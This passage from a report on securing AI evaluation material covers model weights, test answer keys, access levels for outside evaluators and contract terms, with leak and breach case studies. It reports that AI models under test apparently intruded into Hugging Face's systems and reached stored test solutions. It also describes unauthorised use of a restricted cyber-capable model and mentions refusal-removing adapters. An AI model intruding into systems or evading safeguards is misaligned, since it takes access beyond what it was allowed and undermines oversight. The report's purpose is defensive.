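The 15-person evaluator could begin with eight entries. The table applies the four questions to each.

| Item | What a thief gains | For how long | Can the evaluator undo the loss? | Cost of protection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified copy of an open-weight model | Nothing | – | No loss to undo | A hash check | Open |
| Test software with a few harmless sample questions | Almost nothing | – | No need | Secrecy would stop others checking the method | Open |
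| Adapter that removes refusals from a public model | A small saving of time and money | Until similar adapters are public, if they are not already | No | Low | Internal |
| Harmless private test questions with answers | A way to cheat on the test | Until the evaluator retires the test | Partly, by writing new questions | Outsiders can't check the questions | Internal |
| Virology questions, expert answers and transcripts of models answering them | Expert advice, and a way to cheat | Until public models answer nearly all of them correctly | No | Fewer staff can help with marking | Restricted |
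| Detailed list of dangerous topics for filtering training data | A guide to what experts fear most | Probably years | No | Low, since few people need it | Restricted |
| Logins and API keys for unreleased models | Use of models the public can't yet reach | Until the key expires or the model is public | Partly, by cancelling the key | A few minutes per login | Restricted |
| Scores for an unreleased model | Knowledge of which model is worth stealing | Until release | No | Delayed warnings | Restricted, then open |

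The adapter would move up to restricted if it fitted a developer's unreleased model, or if its training data contained expert answers about pathogens. The harmless questions would move up if a company or government planned to base a release decision on them, because cheating on them would then have serious consequences.

Cancelling a stolen key ends the thief's access but does not recover the answers the thief already has. Keys should therefore expire when a project ends, even if nobody suspects a theft.

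Half the entries are restricted, but the questions, transcripts, topic list and scores could fit in a few folders on one server, and the keys in a password manager. Most of the 15 staff would need none of them on an ordinary day.

The evaluator should review the list every six months and whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears. The evaluator can run its private virology questions on that model using its own machines. If the model answers nearly all of them correctly, a thief would gain little from the answer key. But the test will also no longer distinguish between strong models, so the evaluator will need to write a harder one.

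## Whether more copies in more places create weak links

The evaluator's inventory gives each item one line, but an item can be in several places. A restricted adapter might sit on a cluster, in last night's backup, on two students' laptops and with the developer whose model it fits. It stays secret only if every holder protects their copy, because a thief can get the same file from the most careless holder as from the best-guarded data centre.

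The weak-link argument favors sharing as little as possible. Its strength depends on how likely each holder is to fail to protect its copy and whether holders tend to fail together. Sharing also has benefits, which counting copies leaves out.

### The chance that somebody fails

Write p₁ for the chance that one holder loses the item within a year, whether through a break-in, a mistake or a dishonest employee, p₂ for the next holder's chance, and so on up to pₙ. Suppose the failures are independent, which means that one holder's loss makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that at least one of the n holders loses the item is then

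1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Nobody has measured these chances for AI material, so the numbers in the table are invented. The developer has a 2% chance of losing a model in a given year, and each outside site has a 5% chance unless the table gives another figure.

| Who holds the model | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|
| The developer alone | 2% |
| The developer and two outside sites | 12% |
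| The developer and ten outside sites | 41% |
| The same, if the developer could never fail | 40% |
| The developer and ten outside sites at 2.5% each | 24% |
| The developer and ten outside sites that each keep the model for only two months | 10% |

If the developer has a 2% chance of losing the model and each of ten outside sites has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 41%. The developer's own security barely affects this result. Halving the risk at all ten sites would lower the chance of a loss to 24%, but removing the model from eight of them would lower it to 12% with no security improvements. To reach 12% with ten sites, each would have to cut its risk from 5% to about 1%. Deleting copies promptly also greatly reduces the risk. Ten sites that each keep the model for two months create slightly less risk than two sites that keep it all year.

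When some sites are riskier than others, it matters which copies are removed. Suppose nine sites each have a 0.5% chance of a loss and a tenth has a 20% chance. The overall chance of a loss is then 25%. Removing eight of the safer sites would lower it only to 22%, while removing the riskiest one would lower it to 6%.

### When failures coincide

Failures at real holders aren't independent. If all ten sites in the example always failed together and the developer never failed on its own, the chance of a loss would be 5%, the same as for one outside site. If no two holders failed in the same year, it would be 52%, the sum of the separate chances. The true figure could be anywhere between the two.

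Failures can coincide because sites share a supplier. Suppose each site still has a 5% chance of a loss, but 3 percentage points of that come from a cloud company that all ten use and the rest from the site's own mistakes. The overall chance of at least one loss falls from 41% to 23%.

Fireworks AI, a start-up that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, is one such supplier. It suffered two intrusions in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the second began at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced an incident to Fireworks, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). The attacker at Uber used Fireworks' valid login, and Uber's alerts did not go off.

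Sharing a supplier lowers the chance that a given secret leaks from at least one site, but it also lets one failure expose many different secrets. Ten sites that each have a 5% annual chance of failure will average one site failure every two years, whether or not they share a supplier. If the sites fail separately, each failure exposes one site's material, but if they all fail together, a failure happens once every 20 years on average and exposes everything that all ten hold.

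Fireworks lost model material as well as business data. For a limited set of accounts, the intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks linked the attacks to a wider crime wave in which gangs steal access to language models and resell it, leaving the victim to pay for the computing. The intruders may therefore not have been looking for the models themselves, and a small customer could lose unfinished weights to thieves who weren't targeting it.

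The start-up that trains on rented machines is exposed in the same way, and it may not hear about a loss quickly. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, Fireworks reported no sign of leaked model data in its first notice, on 9 October, but a month later added dataset fragments and unfinished weights to its account of the incident. Notion learned of the incident on 2 November, then cut its connection and deleted its data from Fireworks' systems. The start-up should list its host, and any company the host rents machines from, as holders of its weights. It should also delete training snapshots it no longer needs.

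### Weights that recipients passed on

The best-known leak of model weights involved LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights each, which Meta announced in February 2023. Meta had chosen to share the weights with researchers, who could apply to download them, and it approved applications case by case. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society were all eligible.

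Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, as the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) complained in a letter to Meta. It became the most powerful language model anyone could download, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta filed takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, but nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

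Neither Vice nor CyberScoop identified the person who uploaded the weights. The uploader may have been an approved researcher or someone who got around the approval process, which Meta said some people had tried to do. Either way, each approved download put a complete copy on a machine that Meta did not control.

The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests. Suppose it had approved only 1,000 people, and each had a one in 200 chance of leaking the weights. A leak would then have been 99% likely, so checking applicants one at a time offers little protection when the list is long. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", since most of the public still had no official access while any malicious person could get the model. A developer that plans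 to send weights to hundreds of people should first consider whether it would accept making them public.

Mistral, a French AI company, shared a model much more narrowly, with what chief executive Arthur Mensch called "a few selected" customers, and it still leaked. Around 28 January 2024, someone posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets. Mensch confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model, VentureBeat reported.

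The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace its source. A watermark may deter a leaker who knows about it, but it can't stop the file from spreading. Somebody had also quantised the copy, rounding its weights so that the model needs less memory and runs on weaker computers. Even so, it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model at the time, in most early tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Developers that stop guarding a model when they finish the next one may be exposing weights that other people still want.

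Mistral seemed relaxed about the loss. Mensch said the company had distributed the model "quite openly", and joked that the person who posted it "might consider attribution". Meta later released LLaMA's successor for free. Neither case is evidence of great harm, but both show that weights can leak without anyone breaking into a computer. The number of people who can download a model therefore matters, as well as the number of organisations.

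Two cases are too few to estimate a leak rate. There is nothing to report when a recipient keeps a model secret, and most leaks on the public record were by people who wanted everyone to have the model.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

News reports also used the word "leak" in April 2026 for an incident in which the weights apparently never left Anthropic. The company had limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had used it since the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, which Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) dates to 7 April.

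SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group got in with the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic found no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment, according to The Next Web. This may well be the same incident as the misuse of an API key by contractors at data-labelling vendors, described at the start, since the timing matches.

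What a developer can do afterwards depends on whether outsiders have only used the model or have obtained its weights. Anthropic could cut off the unauthorised access, whereas Meta could not stop people who had copies of LLaMA's weights from using them. Unauthorised use can still cause serious harm until the developer ends it, especially if the model can find software vulnerabilities.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, thought thousands of people at the 40 organisations probably had access, and said that a leak "was bound to happen". The formula supports this view. If 2,000 people each had a one in 1,000 chance (again an invented figure) of misusing or losing their login, the chance of at least one such case would be 86%.

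But the login belonged to someone at a contractor, which wasn't one of the 40 organisations Lindner was counting. A list of official recipients can leave out the people who label data, run tests or maintain systems for the developer. The evaluator is also such a contractor, so a developer that counts its holders properly will include the evaluator's staff.

One supplier's breach also seems to have made the next incident easier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that the group worked out where to find the model partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies. An organization that never had the model can therefore weaken the security of those that do, if hackers steal what it knows about how the developer arranges its systems.

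### Benchmark answers at Hugging Face

Attackers can also target a host much smaller than the leading developers. An intruder was active in Hugging Face's systems from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The intruder consisted of OpenAI models under test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that the company's services used. The company's later investigation found that the only customer content the intruder reached was a set of solutions to tests of cyberattack skills, stored in five datasets.

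Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to separate important security alerts from routine ones. It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications, and verified that its published software was clean. Tampering would have mattered to far more people than the stolen solutions did, because laboratories everywhere download models from the site.

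The intruder moved through several internal systems over a weekend, when a 15-person nonprofit would probably have had nobody watching. The company then rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

This case shows that an evaluator can't assume its tests are safe just because it holds no weights, or because it keeps the tests with a host that has its own security team. But it is a single unusual case, so it can't show how often anyone tries to steal test answers.

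### The case for sharing

Large developers have security lapses too, although the argument so far treats the developer as safe and everyone else as a risk. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. It also lists two lapses at Anthropic in March 2026, before the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview. A misconfigured system revealed information about the model early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

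None of these lapses exposed weights. Even when the developer is careless, outside copies still add a lot of risk. If the developer in the earlier example had a 20% chance of a loss instead of 2%, ten outside sites would raise the total from 20% to 52%, an increase of 32 percentage points instead of 39.

Attackers may also prefer the developer, since it has more worth stealing. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the most dangerous models are likely to be internal ones, including versions without safeguards and versions trained to bring out dangerous abilities. A thief who wants those has no reason to attack a university that has never had them. For outside sites, the chances in the formula would then be much lower than their weak security suggests.

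A thief who wants a model that the university does have will probably choose the easiest copy. How much extra copies add to the risk depends on the thief's resources. A thief who can attempt only one break-in and picks the weakest site succeeds 5% of the time whether there are two outside sites or ten, but a state agency can try all of them. The preference for large developers also gives no protection against leaks like Mistral's, where a recipient's employee passed the model on.

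The best reason for sharing is that outsiders find faults. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Meta argued that seeing how others use its models helps its teams improve them and fix vulnerabilities. Even the senators who criticised Meta accepted that a full copy allows research and testing that are harder on closed systems. After the July breach, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

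Much of this work requires access to a model, but only some of it requires a copy of the weights. Mozilla found its vulnerabilities without Anthropic publishing any weights. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered hosted access, in which researchers work on a model that stays on the developer's or a trusted host's machines. Where hosted access is enough for the research, it removes most of the conflict between letting outsiders examine a model and keeping its weights secret.

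Keeping models with a few companies has its own dangers. The senators warned that centralisation could stifle competition and entrench the largest firms. Centralisation also lets those firms decide who may study their products. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company's caution may achieve little, because another can publish a similar model with minimal testing. They propose basing each model's openness on evidence about its safety, instead of defaulting to openness or secrecy.

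An organisation with only one copy could also lose it. If a copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a year, for instance by ransomware or a failed disk, two independent copies have a one in 10,000 chance of both being destroyed. Extra copies therefore protect against destruction, even though they increase the risk of theft. An encrypted backup provides most of that protection with little added risk of theft, as long as the key is kept somewhere else and two people can access it.

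### Copies of weights

The argument against extra copies of weights is strong whenever a thief would gain much more from them than from public models. One leak gives away the whole model permanently, and both LLaMA and miqu-1-70b spread quickly after someone posted them. A developer should send such weights only to groups whose research can't be done another way, and set a date for those groups to delete them.

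The university group can apply the same reasoning to a restricted adapter. If 12 members keep it on their laptops, and each laptop has a 1% chance of theft or infection in a year, the chance that at least one copy is compromised is about 11%. A single copy on a shared cluster would be safer even if the cluster had a 5% annual chance of a break-in. The group would also have to stop members from downloading the adapter to their laptops again.

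Open-weight models need none of this, and the group can keep as many copies of them as it finds useful.

### Copies of fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data is harder to confine because people have to write and check it, often at another company. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In April 2026 it confirmed a breach (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that the breach may have exposed how several leading developers train their models.

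None of the three customers could have prevented this by protecting its own servers better. Because they all used Mercor, a single break-in put rival companies' secrets at risk together.

Unlike weights, a dataset can usefully be split among the people working on it. Suppose ten contractors each have a 5% chance of leaking the data they hold. If each has the complete dataset, there is a 40% chance that all of it leaks. If each has a different tenth, there is still a 40% chance that something leaks, but on average only 5% of the data does. A university group that pays virologists to write answers can therefore give each of them only their own questions, and ask them to delete their files after delivery. The full set needs to exist only where the group trains its model.

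This works less well when a small part is dangerous by itself. If one answer explains how to overcome a particularly difficult step, a thief may not need the rest, so the group should keep that answer off contractors' computers.

### Copies of evaluations

Testing a model on someone else's machines requires sending it the test questions, and each company that handles them along the way may keep a copy. From July to November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing unique web addresses and decoy passwords. Outsiders then visited the addresses and used some of the passwords (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*).

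OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model hosts, dropped three of them in November after researchers found that attackers had been stealing prompts for months. It also made 125 connections ineligible for a "zero data retention" label, which means that the host keeps no prompts, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). An evaluator should not rely on such a label to protect test questions that must stay secret. It can avoid a middleman and an unknown host by running open-weight models on its own machines and testing closed models directly through their developers.

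The model has to be given only the questions, so the evaluator can keep the answer key on its own server and mark the answers there. One working copy of the key is then enough, even if five companies have received the questions. Correct answers from a very capable model would still be on the host's machines, which matters if the subject is virology.

Sharing harmless test questions with more evaluators is often worth the risk. Two or three other evaluators could find mistakes in the questions, and if they leaked, the evaluator who wrote them would only have to write new ones. The evaluator can give each partner a version with a few questions worded slightly differently. If those questions later turn up in public or in a model's training data, the evaluator can tell from the wording whose copy leaked and stop sharing with that partner until it has found the cause.

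## Agreeing on access between developers and outside researchers

An outside evaluator can test only what the developer gives it access to. In the simplest arrangement, it sends questions to a model and reads the answers, which makes rare behaviour hard to find. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer to a question 1% of the time, the evaluator has to ask the question roughly 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. Some developers also share log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. The evaluator can then calculate the chance of that exact answer even if the model never gives it during testing.

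Outsiders can also use log-probabilities to work out details of a closed model's size and architecture, according to research cited in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Most other kinds of deeper access likewise make a test more informative but leave more to steal or leak.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. They reviewed published evaluation reports, existing standards and research, and consulted experts. They then proposed three access levels (AL1 to AL3), each including everything in the one before it.

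| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | When the authors suggest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs and written reasoning; test training snapshots and a version that does not refuse; switch safety filters on and off | Broad topics in the training data, the system prompt, how the safeguards work and perform, and brief statements about internal tests | Minor updates, or new models that pose little systemic risk |
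| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data, change how it selects tokens, and see log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Tool configurations, settings, and detailed descriptions of internal testing methods | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Read and change the model's internal calculations, fine-tune it towards any chosen objective, and test the filters directly | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, and rules on employee access | Major jumps when the release decision depends on the results, or when technical tools can protect the model |

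Even AL1 can be dangerous, because it includes a model with reduced safeguards. A thief who wants help with a virus would gain more from a login to that model than from the log-probabilities of a model that still refuses to help.

The levels differ more in access than in time. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators at AL1 lack the time to design new tests, yet their tables give AL1 and AL2 the same minimum of 20 business days. In 2025, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Evaluators gain little from detailed documents if they have no time to read them. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test because they reduce the number of samples needed.

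The evidence for AL3 comes mostly from open-weight models, where researchers with full access have found harmful behaviours that they could not find by questioning alone. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such methods on a closed model. But they relied on public documents, so some developers may have given more access than they disclosed. They considered AL2 already achievable because they thought it unlikely to pose significant security risks and expected existing technical and legal safeguards to deal with any that remained.

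### How access can go wrong

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, examines the risks in more detail. It draws on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and civil society, mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. Google supported the project, and it covered only closed models.

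The study orders the risks by how much access and skill an attacker needs. Operational failures, such as a misplaced file or an account that stays open after a project ends, require the least. Adversarial probing requires more, and involves using prompts to get around a model's safeguards or logging in with stolen credentials. Structural exploitation requires the most, and means stealing the model, altering it, or learning enough about its training to build a similar one. An attacker can move from one stage to the next, for example by using a forgotten account to reach a system with more privileges. The attacker may end up with a copy of the model or use its abilities to cause harm.

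Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A rating of high means the attack would be much harder without that access, medium means the access helps meaningfully, and low means it helps only indirectly. The table shows part of their matrix.

| Kind of access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Access left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
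| Sending queries | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing model internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |

In the risk matrix, changing a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, and queries and evaluation data are the least risky, though no kind is free of risk. The ratings are meant to be indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the examples come from settings other than third-party evaluation, so the matrix is a good list of what could go wrong but does not show how often it does.

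Suppose the 15-person evaluator is testing an unreleased model's knowledge of virology, using a version that does not refuse requests. A stolen API key falls in the cell for "sending queries" and "stolen logins", which Hurel and colleagues rate medium. They recommend that the developer require multifactor login and hardware keys and grant only the privileges the work needs. Both organisations should train staff and watch for unusual activity, and the contract should require notice of breaches.

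A hardware key protects a person's login, but test software usually runs unattended with an API key. The developer should therefore accept that key only from the evaluator's own server, only for this model, and only until the test ends. It could also limit the key to 4,000 requests, which would be enough to ask 107 questions ten times each on three versions of the model (3,210 requests). That limit would hinder a thief who wanted to train a copy on the model's answers, but not one who wanted 20 answers about a virus. The rating for this test should be high, because a stolen key would give the thief what the public model's safeguards withhold.

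The matrix is less reliable as a complete checklist. It gives no rating for stolen logins under tools and outside connections, although the study elsewhere lists API credentials as part of that kind of access.

Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access. Developers decide case by case, their security expectations differ, and the same words can mean different things. For example, Hurel and colleagues' own study borrows the labels AL1 to AL3 but places the model's raw reasoning at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues place it at AL1. The study also includes full access to the weights in AL3, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes it in white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues describe white-box access that could work through an interface, without the weights leaving the developer's servers. An agreement should therefore list the exact functions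 the evaluator will have and not rely on a label.

The study recommends a common vocabulary that matches each type of evaluation to the access it needs, and shared practices for granting, monitoring and ending access. It also recommends that developers and evaluators collect data on incidents and use it to revise the matrix. This data would be especially useful because the matrix's ratings currently rest on expert judgement.

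### Granting access without handing over weights

Developers can let outsiders study a model in several ways without giving them a usable copy.

| Method | Research it permits | What can still leak | Main cost | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Tests of the released model with its safeguards | Test questions; answers that help someone train a copy | Usage fees | Routine |
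| Extended interface | Tests before release, without safeguards, or with log-probabilities | Dangerous answers; details of the architecture | Developer's staff time | Several developers have offered parts of it |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Tests for abilities that prompts do not bring out | The evaluator's training data; use of the altered model | Computing for each training run | Available for some models; unfiltered versions need a special arrangement |
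| Remote access to internals | Reading and changing the model's calculations | Data that could help someone reconstruct parts of the model | A large computing service and its staff | Works for open-weight models; little tried on closed ones |
| Supervised room or loaned machine | Whatever the developer installs | Anything people remember, note down or photograph | Travel, equipment and supervision | Established in other industries |
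| Confidential computing | Running a protected model, or private tests, on another party's machines | Outputs; data exposed by flaws in hardware or software | Slower computing and specialist set-up | Hardware is on sale, but complete systems are hard to deploy |

An extended interface is enough for most tests of dangerous knowledge. It also suits a small evaluator, which can work from its own office and doesn't have to guard any weights. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, announced in February 2026, similarly gives vetted security researchers more permissive models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters work, but a small nonprofit can't assume it would get the same.

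Hosted fine-tuning may be riskier for the evaluator than for the developer. If the university group uploads its virologists' answers to see what a closed model could learn from them, it creates another copy of its most sensitive dataset. It should first try the experiment on an open-weight model on its own machines. If the experiment requires the closed model, the group should send the smallest useful part of the data and agree with the developer on when it will delete both the data and the fine-tuned model.

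### Remote access to a model's internals

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) shows that many researchers can study one hosted model in depth. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, NDIF is now available free to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. Other researchers can install its open-source software, NNsight, on their own hardware.

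*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers can read or change a model's calculations without downloading the model. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, and NNsight turns it into instructions that NDIF carries out where the model is running. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models as large as Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, and says users can load others on demand, including training snapshots.

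The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant for the service. A small evaluator could not build an equivalent, but a university group with a US collaborator can use this one for free.

NDIF hosts open models, whose weights are not secret, so it is not yet evidence that such access is safe for closed models. A developer that installed similar software would have to block requests for the weights and limit what else users could download. Activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates as it processes text, take up a lot of space. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, a 1,000-token document generates 2 gigabytes. With an egress limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a researcher could download the activations for only five such documents daily. Running the analysis where the model is hosted and releasing only the results would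 be faster and protect the model better.

### Rooms, loaned machines and protected hardware

A supervised room is useful when an evaluator needs to read internal reports or inspect a model in ways that no interface allows. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use document review rooms, escorts and staff screening for outside inspections.

Working in the developer's room is a heavy burden for small organisations. If the evaluator sends three people for 20 business days, a fifth of its staff is away for four weeks. Hotels and meals at $250 per person per day, including weekends, cost $21,000 before flights. A loaned laptop that connects only to the developer's system is cheaper, but nobody would notice if its user photographed the screen. The developer could require the room only for the few most sensitive documents and let the evaluator's staff do the rest of the work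 from their own office.

Confidential computing could protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's test questions. Gekker and colleagues describe how a developer could run a closed model on someone else's machines and still control the weights. An evaluator could send encrypted test questions to the developer after checking a signed record of the software that would process them. If that software stores nothing, the developer's staff never see the questions. The evaluator would need someone able to judge whether the software behaves that way.

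Confidential computing can now run with little loss of speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same eight-chip server with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems answered prompts 1% to 3% more slowly, but standard software lost 30% to 40% of its speed, and training slowed by 10% to 13%. At a 40% loss, a test that normally takes three days would take five.

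The slowdown also depends on the type of work. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested the earlier H200 chip, found that the slowdown was large for short inputs processed a few at a time and shrank as inputs and batches grew. An evaluator that runs thousands of questions together would therefore lose less speed than a researcher trying one short prompt after another. On the older H100 chip, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the loss of throughput was fairly steady and that a larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

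Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They measured speed but did not test whether the protection works. Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and systems in everyday use. There is no common standard for verifying different manufacturers' protected hardware, and encryption keys are hard to manage at scale. A small evaluator should use confidential computing if a developer or cloud host offers a working system, but building its own would be unwise.

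### What an agreement should settle

The technical arrangement leaves several questions for the contract. Reasonable terms for the 15-person evaluator would be:

- Only named people have access, each through their own login. Logins expire on the last day of the project, and the evaluator reports within a day if anyone leaves.
- The developer logs who connects, when, and how many requests they send. It reads the test questions and answers only if it suspects a breach, and never trains on them.
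- The evaluator deletes dangerous transcripts on a fixed date but keeps its scores and enough encrypted evidence to defend its findings. The developer deletes the evaluator's questions and training data on the same date.
- Each side tells the other about a suspected breach within 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know what was lost.
- Both sides name every subcontractor and cloud host that will handle the material, and those companies accept the same terms.
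- The developer has ten business days to ask for the removal of security-sensitive details from a report. It can't change the conclusions or block publication.
- Each side's liability has a limit that its insurance can cover, except for deliberate misuse.

Hurel and colleagues recommend several clauses for access agreements, including expiry dates, data destruction and breach notices. They also suggest banning the bulk logging of answers that someone could use to train a copy of the model. The ban needs careful wording, because an evaluator without records can't answer a developer who disputes its results. The agreement could let the evaluator store answers for the tests it has described, but forbid using them for training.

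A developer may want the evaluator to accept unlimited liability, since a stolen model could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A claim that large would bankrupt a small nonprofit without covering the developer's loss, and careful organisations might refuse to sign. The developer is better able to insure against the loss and controls most of the technical protections. Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control on their list to the developer, and no control of any kind to the evaluator alone.

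Publication terms also have to cover dangerous discoveries. The study proposes that evaluators tell the developer within a set number of hours if they find a capability that could cause serious harm, and that they receive legal protection for research in good faith. An evaluator should insist on both, because without the protection it could face legal action over a discovery it was obliged to report.

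The evaluator should ask to keep access to the tested version for some time after a newer one replaces it. Otherwise no one can repeat a disputed test.

### When security keeps evaluators out

Security conditions can unintentionally exclude small evaluators. Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers assess an evaluator's security before granting access. If such an assessment cost $30,000 and three developers each insisted on their own, the evaluator would have to pay $90,000 before testing anything. A large consultancy could afford that more easily, but it may also sell other services to the developers and so be less free to criticise them.

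Developers already have considerable power over their evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside access depends on developers' discretion and that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming who did them. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to soften its report on the current one. Broad security terms make this imbalance worse. If a confidentiality clause covers every weakness the evaluator finds, the developer can suppress the main results. Hurel and colleagues list non-compete clauses among the possible protections for intellectual property. A badly drafted non-compete could prevent an evaluator from working for rival developers and leave it dependent on a single customer.

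Developers can point out that the group that used Mythos Preview without permission reportedly got in with the login of someone at a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. That is a good reason for firm rules about logins, but not for making every evaluator meet the standards of a company that stores weights. If the model stays on the developer's machines, the evaluator mainly has to protect its logins, test questions and transcripts. The developer can lend the evaluator hardware keys or a locked-down laptop for far less than an audit costs.

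A shared standard would also help. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum supports, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues expect emerging standards like this one to reduce the time spent negotiating terms. If all three developers in the example accepted one security assessment, the evaluator would pay $30,000 instead of $90,000.

Shared standards could still favour established firms, depending on who writes them. Gekker and colleagues argue that assessments should suit different types of organisation and that developers should not be able to use trade secrets as a veto. But several of them work for Irregular, which sells audits to AI companies, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations. Small nonprofits and universities should therefore have a say in setting the requirements. A developer that turns down an evaluator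 on security grounds should also give its reasons in writing, which would make it harder to use security as a pretext for excluding critics.

### What laws and codes ask of developers

The European Union has the most detailed rules on outside evaluation among those considered here. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

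The security association ASIS International reports that companies that sign the Code must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for their models and physical infrastructure. They must protect against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft throughout a model's life, as well as risks from insiders. The developer therefore remains responsible for protecting the model while an outsider tests it, and has to secure the evaluator's cooperation through the contract.

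The Code also requires independent evaluation. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the final text kept this requirement despite earlier talk of removing it. Developers must give evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources, including access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

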